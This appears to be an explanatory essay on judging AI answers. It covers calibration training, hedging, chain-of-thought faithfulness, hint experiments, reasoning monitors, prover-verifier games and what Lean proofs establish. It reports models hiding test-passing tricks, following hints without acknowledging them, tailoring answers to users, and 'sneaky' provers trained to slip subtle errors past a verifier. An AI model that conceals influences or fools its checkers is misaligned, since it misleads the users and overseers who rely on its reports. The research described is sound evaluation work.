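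| Training | Correct | Calibration error | AUROC | Correct, unfamiliar | Calibration error, unfamiliar | AUROC, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On familiar questions, RLCR almost eliminated calibration error with little loss of accuracy. It also improved ranking, but an AUROC of 0.69 still means that a wrong answer ranks above a right one in nearly a third of comparisons. On unfamiliar questions, calibration got worse while ranking held up. For a reader who keeps records, this is better than the reverse, because they can use past results to correct percentages that are too high, but not to tell which answers are wrong when the percentages are all alike.

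Most of the benefit came from the reward. Asking the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a figure only reduced its calibration error from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was 0.09 even when it was told to skip the analysis. Adding "think about how sure you are" to a question is therefore unlikely to improve an ordinarily trained model's calibration much, at least if it resembles this one.

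Other experiments found larger losses on unfamiliar tasks. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026), a model trained with the Brier penalty had a calibration error of about 0.16 and an AUROC of 0.83 on trivia like its training questions, compared with 0.33 and 0.67 on school maths. Wu and colleagues did the reverse, training a 4-billion-parameter model on maths and testing it on SimpleQA. Its AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70, a real improvement in ranking, and its calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46. But it got only 6% of the questions right, so if the remaining error was all overconfidence, its average stated confidence was about 52%. Wu and colleagues point out that this calibration error rivals Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but Gemini's was very poor.

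The first attempt applied the threshold rule directly, telling the model a different threshold *t* with each question. The model barely responded to the threshold and refused too often, even when mistakes carried no penalty. Training with one fixed penalty is easier, but *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that it suits only one level of caution. The paper reports a method that does adjust to different targets, so the earlier failure may have come from the training method and not the rule.

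Models also use only a small part of the confidence scale, which is harder to fix. Wang and colleagues sampled answers to maths problems from three recent small models, and fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 50%, even though many answers were wrong. When they trained one of these models, Qwen3-8B, with RLCR, its calibration error fell but its AUROC didn't rise. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of maths problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) also found that right and wrong answers clustered at the same few confidence values, even after calibration training.

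Reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the model tries, so a confidence of 30% can't become more common if the model hardly ever states it. Wang and colleagues proved that training pushes on each value in proportion to how often the model uses it. A model that starts with nearly all its answers at 95% or 100% can improve its calibration by shifting between those two values, without learning which answers deserve the lower one. This may be why Damani and colleagues saw ranking improve and Wang and colleagues didn't. Damani's model had only learned to predict text when the training began, whereas Wang's model, Qwen3-8B, had already been through reasoning training.

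Wang and colleagues' remedy is to show the model examples from across the whole confidence scale before reinforcement learning starts. For each question, they sampled 50 answers and calculated the share that were correct. They then set each answer's target confidence halfway between that share and 100% if the answer was right, or 0% if it was wrong. If 60% were correct, a right answer got a target of 80% and a wrong one 30%. This improved calibration and ranking for five training methods across 16 sets of questions, with similar accuracy. The models were small and were trained and tested mostly on questions with definite answers, and none of this work establishes how much the leading developers use these methods.

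### Confessions

OpenAI researchers tested a related design in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025). After answering, the model writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions and where it fell short. The reward for this report depends only on its honesty, and admitting a fault doesn't reduce the reward for the answer. A model that used a trick to get a program past its tests therefore gains no reward by hiding the trick in its confession.

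Keeping the rewards separate also avoids a problem with combined scores. Tan and colleagues found that when one score covers both the answer and the confidence, a badly weighted penalty can reward a model for making its answer worse. A confession's reward can't do this if it has no effect on how the model learns to answer. But a model can only confess what it can detect, and it may not detect that a formula it learned as true is false. Confessions are therefore more useful for finding shortcuts and ignored instructions than for finding false beliefs.

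### Hedging and perceived difficulty

Most answers don't include a confidence percentage, so readers rely on phrases such as "possibly" or "I'm not certain". *MRI-Eval* (Radau, 2026) tested whether such phrases predict errors. Four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered 1,365 questions about MRI physics and scanner operation in their own words. The three strongest got 58–61% right and the fourth 37%. Across all 5,460 answers, hedging language predicted errors with an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than guessing.

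An answer without hedges is therefore hardly more likely to be right than any other. But a hedge may still signal an error when one does appear. If 4% of wrong answers and 1% of right ones contained a hedge, a hedged answer would be much more suspect, with a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of an error. The AUROC would still be only 0.515, because so few answers would contain a hedge. Radau concludes that hedging can't identify unreliable answers. That is right for sorting a whole set of answers, but I would still check a hedged one.

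Giving a model documents to work from doesn't make its confidence reliable either. *CalibraRL* (2026) measured confidence in answers based on retrieved text, before any calibration training. Accuracy tended to rise with confidence, but the calibration error was 0.318, and many wrong answers had a confidence above 0.8.

A model's sense of which questions are easy can also be a poor guide. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested 38 models on 60 graduate economics problems, with and without a short passage that looked relevant but wasn't needed. The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points on average. In separate conversations, the models had rated each original problem's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it. The passage cut accuracy from 67% to 49% on the quarter they rated easiest, and from 38% to 32% on the quarter they rated hardest.

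Part of that difference arises because a model can't lose accuracy on a problem it never solved in the first place. Such cases made up 42% of the hardest-rated group and 14% of the easiest. Excluding them shrinks the link between rated ease and damage by about a quarter, and excluding every problem that a model solved less than half the time shrinks it by half. The paper's title also overstates the result. The models rated problems with the added passage as easier by only 0.18 points out of 10, which could plausibly be chance (p = 0.071), and a difficulty rating is not a stated probability that an answer is right. The firmer finding is that a low difficulty rating gave little protection against a distracting detail. A nurse who pastes in a patient's whole history may well add such details.

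### What readers infer from confident wording

People read more into wording and length than these measurements justify. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues asked people to read a model's explanation of each answer and estimate how likely the answer was to be correct. They then compared these estimates with the model's confidence, measured by its internal probabilities. People overestimated the accuracy of answers with ordinary explanations, and their estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the model's probabilities did. Longer explanations made people more confident but didn't make the answers more accurate.

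When the researchers matched the wording to the model's internal confidence, using phrases such as "I am not sure" where it was low, people's estimates became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. So people can use hedges that carry information about whether an answer is right. The models' internal confidence contained some of that information, but their ordinary wording didn't convey it. These models were older than those in *MRI-Eval*, but if hedging is still unrelated to errors, readers have no more reason to rely on tone now.

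### Where nobody can grade the answer

Every scoring rule needs a grader to judge whether the answer was right. If the grader makes mistakes, the rule rewards the model for predicting the grader's approval instead of the answer's correctness. Suppose a model's answer has a 60% chance of being right, and the grader approves every right answer and 40% of wrong ones. The grader will approve the answer with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76, so the model minimises its expected Brier penalty by stating 76%. That is 16 points higher than the chance that the answer is right, and more training with the same grader would only bring the model's stated confidence closer to 76%.

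A program can check answers to trivia and maths problems against a key. No key exists yet for a long-range forecast, and there may never be one for advice about whether to accept a job. Tan and colleagues note that their method treats each response as one answer that is either completely right or completely wrong, which excludes much of what people ask. The experiments above found that calibration transfers only partially, at best, to unfamiliar questions. They could measure this only because those questions also had answer keys, so they don't show whether calibration transfers to questions that nobody can grade. For those questions, I would treat a stated percentage as an opinion with no established error rate.

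When an answer is long, it may be unclear whether the percentage refers to the whole answer or to one claim in it. It is better to ask for confidence in the claim that matters, such as the dose.

### A calibration table from 100 past answers

A reader who uses a model regularly can test its stated confidence. The nurse would start with 100 past dosing questions whose correct answers are now available from a drug reference or a pharmacist. The questions should be consecutive or randomly sampled, because people remember striking mistakes better than ordinary successes. The nurse would ask the model for its confidence as a percentage, using the same words each time, and then mark each answer right or wrong with the percentage hidden so that it doesn't influence the marking.

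Most stated confidence values are high, so three bands with plenty of answers in each are more useful than ten of equal width. The result might look like this.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95–100% | 50 | 43 | 86% | 74–93% |
| 80–94% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 52–83% |
| Below 80% | 20 | 8 | 40% | 22–61% |

The next time the model states 95% on a similar question, the nurse should read it as about 86%. The plausible ranges are 95% confidence intervals, which are wide because the groups are small. If all three bands had been about 72% correct, the average for the whole set, the stated percentages would have been useless for deciding which answers to check. Here they are moderately useful, with an AUROC of 0.72.

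The table can also help when questions become harder. The top band contains 60% of the right answers (43 of 72) and 25% of the wrong ones (7 of 28), a likelihood ratio of 2.4. If the nurse expects only half the answers on a new ward to be right, a stated confidence of 95% or more raises the chance that an answer is right to about 70%, not the 86% found on the old questions. This assumes the model's confidence separates right from wrong answers as well on the new questions as on the old ones. Grading twenty or thirty answers from the new ward would give a rough check. A new version of the model needs a new table, since its developer may have changed how it was trained to state confidence.

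A hundred answers can reveal gross overconfidence, but they are too few to show that a model is very reliable. Even if all 50 answers in the top band had been correct, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 6%, so the nurse should keep looking up any dose that could seriously harm a patient.

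## What shown reasoning reveals about the answer

Unlike a stated percentage, the reasoning above the dosing formula has steps that the nurse can read and question. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and developers of "reasoning models" train them to write a long one before answering. Readers can easily take it for an account of how the model reached its answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI.

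Written reasoning can serve as computation that helps the model reach an answer, as a report of why it gave that answer, or as an argument the reader can check. It can serve any one of these purposes without the others. If a model asked for a drug dose fills a page with abbreviations nobody can follow and arrives at the right dose, the page worked as computation but is useless as an argument. If it writes "I chose 50 mg because you suggested it", the report may be accurate, but it gives a nurse no reason to believe 50 mg is right. If it recalls the dose from memory and then writes a derivation that a pharmacist can confirm, the argument is sound even though the model didn't find the answer that way.

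### Right answers from damaged reasoning

Researchers can test whether a model uses its written reasoning to compute an answer by damaging the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short and inserted mistakes into them. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) recounts that models could still reach the correct answer afterwards. The models may have been able to answer without the reasoning, or they may have corrected the mistake without writing the correction down.

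Current reasoning models write much more, but they don't necessarily need all of it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) describes two recent studies that support this. Boppana and colleagues measured activity inside models and found that the models often settle on an answer early and then keep writing. Ye and colleagues found that after the first 70–85% of a chain of reasoning, further text had less and less influence on the final answer.

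A false step therefore doesn't prove that the answer is wrong. Suppose a pharmacist would find a false step in 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. If right and wrong answers were equally common, three in four answers with a false step would be wrong. That is a good reason to look up the dose, but the other one in four would still be right.

### The hint experiment

Testing whether reasoning is an accurate report is harder, because nobody can directly observe what led to an answer. Researchers get around this by planting an influence themselves. Chen and colleagues ran the best-known version in 2025, and it works like this:

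1. The model answers a multiple-choice question and picks, say, C.
2. The researchers ask the question again with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A.
3. If the model switches to A, they count the hint as having influenced it.
4. A second model, the judge, reads the reasoning and decides whether it acknowledges relying on the hint.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the answers it influenced, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. In the other cases, the reasoning typically gave other reasons for the answer, so a reader would not have known that the hint mattered.

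In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Every hint pointed to a wrong option. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 answers that a hint influenced, with rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models didn't acknowledge hints noticeably more often.

Models acknowledged a hint 79% of the time when it was presented as the result of unauthorised access to the answer key, 54% when it was attributed to a professor, and only 36% when it was presented as the model's own choice in an earlier conversation. A nurse who writes "last time you told me 50 mg" is therefore giving the model roughly the kind of hint that these models were least likely to acknowledge.

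### How much depends on the judge

Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice the original 39%. The hints were more explicit and the model may have changed, but the judge probably explains much of the difference. Young also scored the answers with a second method, which first searched the reasoning for telltale phrases and used AI judges only when it found none. For the professor hint, this method gave 97%, while the main judge gave 54%. A phrase search counts any mention of the professor, whereas the main judge checked whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. Reasoning can mention that opinion and then claim to reach the same answer independently. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, concludes that faithfulness, as these tests measure it, isn't an objective property of a model.

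A replication by Redwood Research, *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, supports this. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, it also found a much higher faithfulness rate for DeepSeek-R1 than Chen and colleagues had. With the older Claude 3 Opus as the judge, the rate was close to the original figure. The rates are more useful for comparing models under one judge than for estimating the chance that a given explanation is complete.

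The Redwood experiment covered thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Anthropic had reported that its newer models hardly used such hints any more, but all of them still followed some, though less often when the hint was wrong. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints comparatively often and rarely acknowledged them. However, these newer models show only a summary of their reasoning, so the full text may have mentioned hints that the summary left out.

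All thirty models acknowledged wrong hints more often than right ones, by a median of 34 percentage points. Some of this gap is an artefact, because a model that switches to the right answer may have solved the problem on its second try, with no influence from the hint to report. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a second try at 52 questions it had got wrong, and it got 16 of them right without any hint. When the Redwood researchers dropped every question that a model ever answered correctly without the hint, the median gap fell to 19 points but persisted for all thirty models.

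A plausible reason for the rest is that when a hint points to a right answer, the model can often find a genuine argument for it and then relies less on the hint, whereas there is no good argument to find for a wrong answer. So if the reasoning openly defers to the nurse's own suggestion, the nurse should treat it as an honest account of how the model reached its answer, but still check the dose.

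### Influences that readers don't see

Reasoning models usually produce two texts, a long "thinking" text and a shorter answer with its own explanation. Many readers see only the answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young took 10,506 cases in which a model's answer had followed a wrong hint and searched both texts for words related to that hint.

| Where hint-related words appeared | Share of answers |
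|---|---|
| Thinking text only | 55.4% |
| Both texts | 32.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The 55.4% may be too high. The search terms included "source", "consistent" and "evaluation", which could appear in thousands of words of reasoning for unrelated reasons. But some models showed a difference too large for this to fully explain. GPT-OSS-120B's thinking text contained the words in 93% of cases and its answers in none, whereas Qwen3.5-27B left them out of the answer in only about 20% of cases. If the nurse can open the full thinking text, it is worth searching it for any dose the question mentioned.

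A model's reasoning is also less likely to mention an influence the model came across while using a tool than one in the question itself. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. The user's leanings appeared either in the question or in something the model retrieved with a tool, such as an email thread. When the answer matched those leanings, every model's reasoning mentioned deciding to tailor it less often if the leanings came through a tool than if they were in the question. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Every model also mentioned tailoring less often when it had to infer the leanings from raw messages than when a summary stated them.

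These were mostly matters of opinion, and the researchers counted only what the reasoning mentioned. They did not test whether the preference caused the answer. Still, an assistant that can read a hospital's email could plausibly pick up a senior doctor's preferred dose in the same way.

Shown reasoning can also omit influences that no one planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models sometimes give the same answer to two opposite questions and adjust their reasoning to fit each time. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether one town is south of another, and yes again with the towns swapped. Reasoning models did this less than others, but still did it.

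### When a model needs its written steps

METR responds to the hint experiments by arguing that reasoning can be informative without being a complete report. The hints were so simple that a model could use them without writing anything down. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* similarly argues that the statements in a chain of thought mostly help the model reach an answer, and mentioning a hint may not help with that. A model that has to work something out in writing is more likely to show how it did so.

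To test this, METR collected hard maths problems with whole-number answers and kept those that a model got wrong in all ten attempts. It then gave each problem a clue to its answer. Some clues stated the answer, while others required work, such as solving a calculation hidden in a record of changes to a program. METR also asked the models to solve each clue without writing any reasoning, to see whether they needed the written steps.

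When the models needed reasoning steps to use a clue, they nearly always showed them. In 21,272 such responses, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed how it had worked out the clue nor mentioned using one. This standard is looser than the one in the hint experiments. Reasoning that did the clue's arithmetic but falsely claimed that the numbers came from a dream would pass, because it shows the steps. When METR passed only reasoning that mentioned the clue, the models were unreliable even with difficult clues.

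METR also built a detector by giving an AI model the problem and the reasoning but not the clue. It flagged 99.3% of the responses that relied on a clue and 3.8% of those that didn't, a likelihood ratio of about 26. It did almost as well on the simplest clues, presumably because a correct answer to a very hard problem is suspicious when the reasoning contains no real solution. Even so, if only 1% of responses relied on a clue, about four in five flagged responses would be false positives.

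The test probably made detection easier than it would be in practice. METR had to press the models to use the clues, which may have led them to mention clues more often. The responses without clues also came from easier problems and different prompts. But *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* found a similar pattern in 11 models from six families. The models followed simple hints without acknowledging them at a rate well above baseline, but followed hints that required computation at close to the baseline rate.

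Another objection is that reasoning can reflect a hint's influence without mentioning the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) found evidence of this. Many of the chains of thought that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness, more than half in some models. Allowing more computation per question raised the rate at which models acknowledged the hint to as much as 90% in some settings. The paper concludes only that failing to mention a hint doesn't prove the reasoning is unfaithful.

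In the dosing example, a model has to work through several steps to get from a patient's age, weight and blood results to a dose. If it needs to write those steps down, it will probably show them. Deferring to a dose given in the question requires no such steps, and METR expects reasoning to reveal least about simple behaviour like this. The easiest precaution is to leave the expected answer out of the question.

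### Words that go with right answers

Even a complete report of how a model reached its answer could describe a mistake. For example, a model that learned a false formula can show each step of applying it. So whether anything in the reasoning predicts a correct answer is a separate question from whether the report is complete.

In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) had four models label what teachers were doing in transcripts of maths lessons, such as restating a pupil's idea or pressing for a reason. The models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also gave a short explanation for each label. The researchers compared 30,300 labels with those of trained educators, then trained a simple classifier to predict from the words of the explanation whether the label was correct. The classifier was right 81% of the time.

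From the published figures, the classifier appears to have accepted about 85% of correct labels and 24% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 3.6. (The abstract instead describes the 85% as the share of errors caught, which would make the ratio about 5.) That would be a useful signal, but the classifier may partly be recognising the type of label. Explanations for "restating" use different words from explanations for "pressing for a reason", and models make more mistakes on some types than on others. Classifiers trained on one type at a time did well on some types and poorly on others.

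Explanations for wrong labels contained more tentative words, such as "might" and "could", and more words such as "think" and "realize". Explanations for correct labels contained more causal words, such as "because" and "therefore". The difference in causal words is statistically interesting but nearly useless to a reader, since they appeared 0.18 times per 100 words with correct labels and 0.12 times with wrong ones. At 20 words per explanation, that is about one causal word in every 28 explanations for correct labels and one in every 42 for wrong labels.

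The paper's own example shows how counting words can go wrong. In explaining a wrong label, the model wrote that a measurement "might not be the whole volume because the object is floating". The researchers took "might" as a sign of the model's uncertainty, but it describes the pupil's idea about the measurement. The same phrase also contains "because", which is supposed to be a good sign.

Tentative words seemed to predict errors much better here than in Radau's study of MRI questions, where hedging did no better than chance. This may be because the models had to justify each label briefly, and a label that fits badly is hard to justify without hedging. But these explanations accompanied the labels, so the result may not apply to the long reasoning that models write before answering. Errors by Claude Sonnet 4.5 were also harder to detect than errors by GPT-5 or o3. Rewarding models for appearing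 to reason carefully could make all such signs less informative.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Even if the wording of an explanation is a weak guide, the nurse can still check its argument. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help people decide whether to accept an AI's recommendation only to the extent that they make the recommendation easier to verify.

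Suppose an AI says that a maze has a path from its entrance to its exit. Without an explanation, a person must trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws the path, the person can check it in seconds. No model, however well trained, can draw a valid path through a maze that doesn't have one, so a path that passes the check is about as honest as a signal can be. A path that runs through a wall doesn't prove the AI's answer wrong, because the maze may have another way out.

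Suppose an AI highlights the sentences that led it to call a film review positive. The review may contain that praise and still go on to call the film terrible. Someone checking the answer has to read the whole review anyway, so the explanation saves no work.

Fok and Weld tested the idea by checking whether, in earlier experiments, a person and an AI together did better than either alone. In 24 cases, they judged that the explanation didn't allow verification. The team beat both in three of these, but it also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence, so the explanation wasn't clearly the cause. In the five cases where the explanation did allow verification, the team always did better than either alone.

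The split is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the experiments after the results were known. Two of the experiments asked people multiple-choice questions about long texts. Fok and Weld classed the one with fixed explanations as not allowing verification and the one where people could question the AI as allowing it. That distinction is reasonable because people could ask follow-up questions in only one of them, but someone who hadn't seen the results might have sorted them differently.

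Their arithmetic also shows why easy checking is valuable even when an AI is usually wrong. Suppose a person identifies images correctly 80% of the time and an AI only 10% of the time, but the AI's explanations let the person spot every correct answer. The person accepts those answers and identifies the rest alone, for an accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%. A persuasive explanation that the person couldn't check might lower their accuracy towards 10%.

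On this account, it matters little for a single decision whether the explanation accurately reports how the model reached its answer. A derivation the model made up afterwards is fine if the nurse can confirm it, whereas a full printout of the model's internal calculations would be accurate but useless. The nurse should therefore ask for details that are easy to check: the name of the formula, the patient's values, and the result of each calculation. A drug reference can confirm the formula, and a calculator can confirm the rest.

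Studies in which wrong explanations misled people mostly fit this theory. Wen and colleagues' persuasive models misled readers who could have checked the passage, but checking was hard because the text was long and they had little time. Fok and Weld also cite experiments in which adding an explanation increased people's trust, in one case regardless of the explanation's quality.

The theory needs refining because checking part of an argument can be easy even when checking all of it isn't. Suppose a derivation has ten steps and the nurse checks three at random. If four steps are wrong, the nurse will find at least one error 83% of the time. If only one is wrong, the chance falls to 30%, though the answer may be just as wrong. A model that makes fewer but subtler mistakes could therefore produce wrong answers that are harder to catch.

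### Training models to write checkable solutions

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to make solutions easier to check by changing what training rewards. They first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on primary-school maths problems, rewarding only correct answers. The model became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. As the training went on, people given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. The decline was steepest on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, where readers most need to spot mistakes.

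The researchers then trained a much smaller model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. The larger model, the prover, had two roles. They rewarded it in the "helpful" role for correct solutions that the verifier judged correct, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that the verifier judged correct. After each round, they trained a new verifier on a mixture that included the latest solutions from both roles, then used it to judge the prover's next solutions.

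Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find wrong solutions that the verifier would accept. This comes close to meeting Spence's condition, since convincing solutions became harder to produce for wrong answers. The helpful prover solved more problems with training, and people given 45 seconds got better and faster at judging its solutions. By the end, they could judge its solutions about as well as the original model's, which had been much less accurate at maths.

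Early sneaky solutions had several obvious mistakes, while later ones were mostly sound with a single subtle flaw, such as turning a sentence into the wrong equation. The same training that made the helpful model easier to check also made people worse at catching the sneaky solutions, although this last finding comes from a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed.

The helpful prover wrote clearer solutions but solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. Training worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, became unstable when it had a tenth of that, and failed to make the verifier more robust when the two were the same size. Training also depended on an answer key, which is available for primary-school maths but not for much professional advice.

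Training a model to write solutions that are easy to check can make it less accurate. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that developers might avoid this by letting the model reason in whatever way works best, then having it write a separate proof for the person checking the answer.

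## What a machine-checked proof or passing test establishes

A reader who checks three steps of a ten-step derivation may miss an error in the other seven. A program can check all ten if the author writes them in a form it can process. This check establishes one exact property of an answer, but readers can easily think it establishes more.

### Hard to find, easy to check

Trying primes in order as factors of 1,022,117 takes 168 failed attempts before reaching 1,009, but confirming the answer, 1,009 × 1,013, takes one multiplication. No wrong pair of factors passes this check, so training a model to pass it can only make the model better at finding factors. The check covers only the product, so a reader who wanted prime factors must also check that 1,009 and 1,013 are prime.

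In July 2026, an AI system helped find an answer of this kind to a famous problem in algebra. A polynomial map turns one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volume near each point, and wherever this isn't zero, the map sends nearby points to different outputs. According to the Jacobian conjecture, a polynomial map whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere can be reversed, so no two inputs give the same output, however far apart they are.

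*A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog What's new, gives a map that breaks this rule. With *u* standing for 1 + *xy*, it sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to these three numbers:

- u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second input, *xy* is −3/2 and *u* is −1/2. The first coordinate of the output is then −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, the second is −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The determinant is −2 at every point, which takes longer to confirm by hand but is routine algebra. Together, the shared output and the constant determinant refute the conjecture.

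Finding the map was much harder. A determinant of this kind could have 1,329 non-constant terms, all of which must cancel, while a polynomial of this degree in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the map. The mathematician Levent Alpöge announced it on 20 July and credited Claude Fable with work leading to it. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) independently verified the map in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the same day.

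This check is short because one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. Most mathematical results need a longer argument. OpenAI released 372 AI-written mathematical results in October 2026, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that only 78 of them were counterexamples. Most of the others were general proofs, which somebody has to check step by step.

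### How a proof checker works

Lean, a programming language in which people can also write proofs, does that checking automatically. This is a complete Lean proof that 3 is odd:

```
theorem three_is_odd : ∃ k : Nat, 3 = 2 * k + 1 := ⟨1, rfl⟩
```

The part before `:=` is the statement that 3 equals 2*k* + 1 for some natural number *k*. The part after it is the proof, which supplies *k* = 1 and has Lean compute both sides. If the proof supplied 2 instead, Lean would reject it, because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5.

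A proof can also cover infinitely many cases. *Lean*, a set of slides by the language's creator, Leonardo de Moura, gives an example about reversing lists. Joining two lists and reversing the result gives the same list as reversing each one and joining them in the opposite order. For [1, 2] and [3], both methods give [3, 2, 1]. The proof starts with the case where the first list is empty. It then shows that if the rule holds for some first list, it still holds after you add an item to the front. Every finite list can be built this way, so the two steps cover them all.

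Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, checks every step of a proof against the rules of logic. Lecture notes from MIT call everything else, including AI-written code, "untrusted search", because the worst a faulty search can do is fail to produce a proof the kernel accepts. So readers don't need to trust whoever wrote the proof.

Machine-checked proofs were rare until recently because they took so much work to write. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about how densely spheres can be packed, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced an AI-written Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that was 13 million lines long and took 11 days.

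### What Lean leaves to people

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement the author meant. Suppose a model is used to prove the twin prime conjecture, that there are infinitely many primes *p* for which *p* + 2 is also prime. If the formal statement requires only that *p* **or** *p* + 2 be prime, instead of *p* **and** *p* + 2, it follows easily from Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. Lean would accept the proof even if the theorem were named "TwinPrimeConjecture".

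Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. This is false in Lean, which counts 0 as a natural number, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Someone would notice this mistake because no proof of the statement would pass. A misstatement that is true and easy to prove, like the one about primes, is more dangerous.

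Checking a statement can take seconds or months, depending on its definitions. One of OpenAI's October results, about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, has a nine-line statement built on a definition from Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts check. The company Axiom's AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups has a statement that depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions from an AI-generated library. Xena's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of these definitions carefully, and considers the proof's success the best evidence that they are right. That view is reasonable, since a wrong definition would probably have made a long proof fail somewhere, but a successful proof is weaker evidence than a person reading the definitions.

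Unwanted assumptions can also get into a proof. Lean lets authors write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, or add their own axioms, even false ones. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* recommends a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. The list should contain only Lean's three standard axioms. But the command doesn't detect a condition that nothing can meet. Notes from a 2026 course at VIASM, a mathematics institute in Hanoi, warn that a theorem with such a condition may be sound but empty. For example, a proof that a dose is safe for every patient who weighs both under 50 kg and over 100 kg would pass with no extra axioms.

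The checker can have bugs too. In July 2026, a false disproof of a famous conjecture got past both Lean's kernel and a slightly outdated independent checker through separate bugs, which developers have since fixed (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026) reports no known case of an independent checker catching an error that a kernel missed. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, one of which has a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, provided standard set theory is consistent (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). A single bug is now less likely to get a false proof past every kernel, but the developers still have to rule out bugs in the surrounding software.

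In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), a mathematician accepts results verified in Lean but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". That is true for anyone who hasn't studied the proof, but the authority is a few programs that many people try to break. Because the same programs check every proof, confidence in them carries over from one proof to the next much better than confidence in an author's judgment does.

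Readers can guard against a misstated theorem by writing the statement themselves. A Lean tool called comparator then checks that the prover has proved exactly that statement, using the same definitions and only permitted axioms. The Lean Language Reference recommends it for any proof that might be malicious, including all unreviewed AI-generated proofs. It prevents the prover from substituting an easier statement, though the reader can still write the wrong one.

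A small audit suggests that these errors are common. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes an AI-written website's recheck of the 26 Lean files behind its claims. Six kernels accepted all 26, but 13 statements on the site claimed more than the files proved. AI models also compared the statements with the files, so they may have missed some errors or misjudged others.

### The manuscripts of autumn 2026

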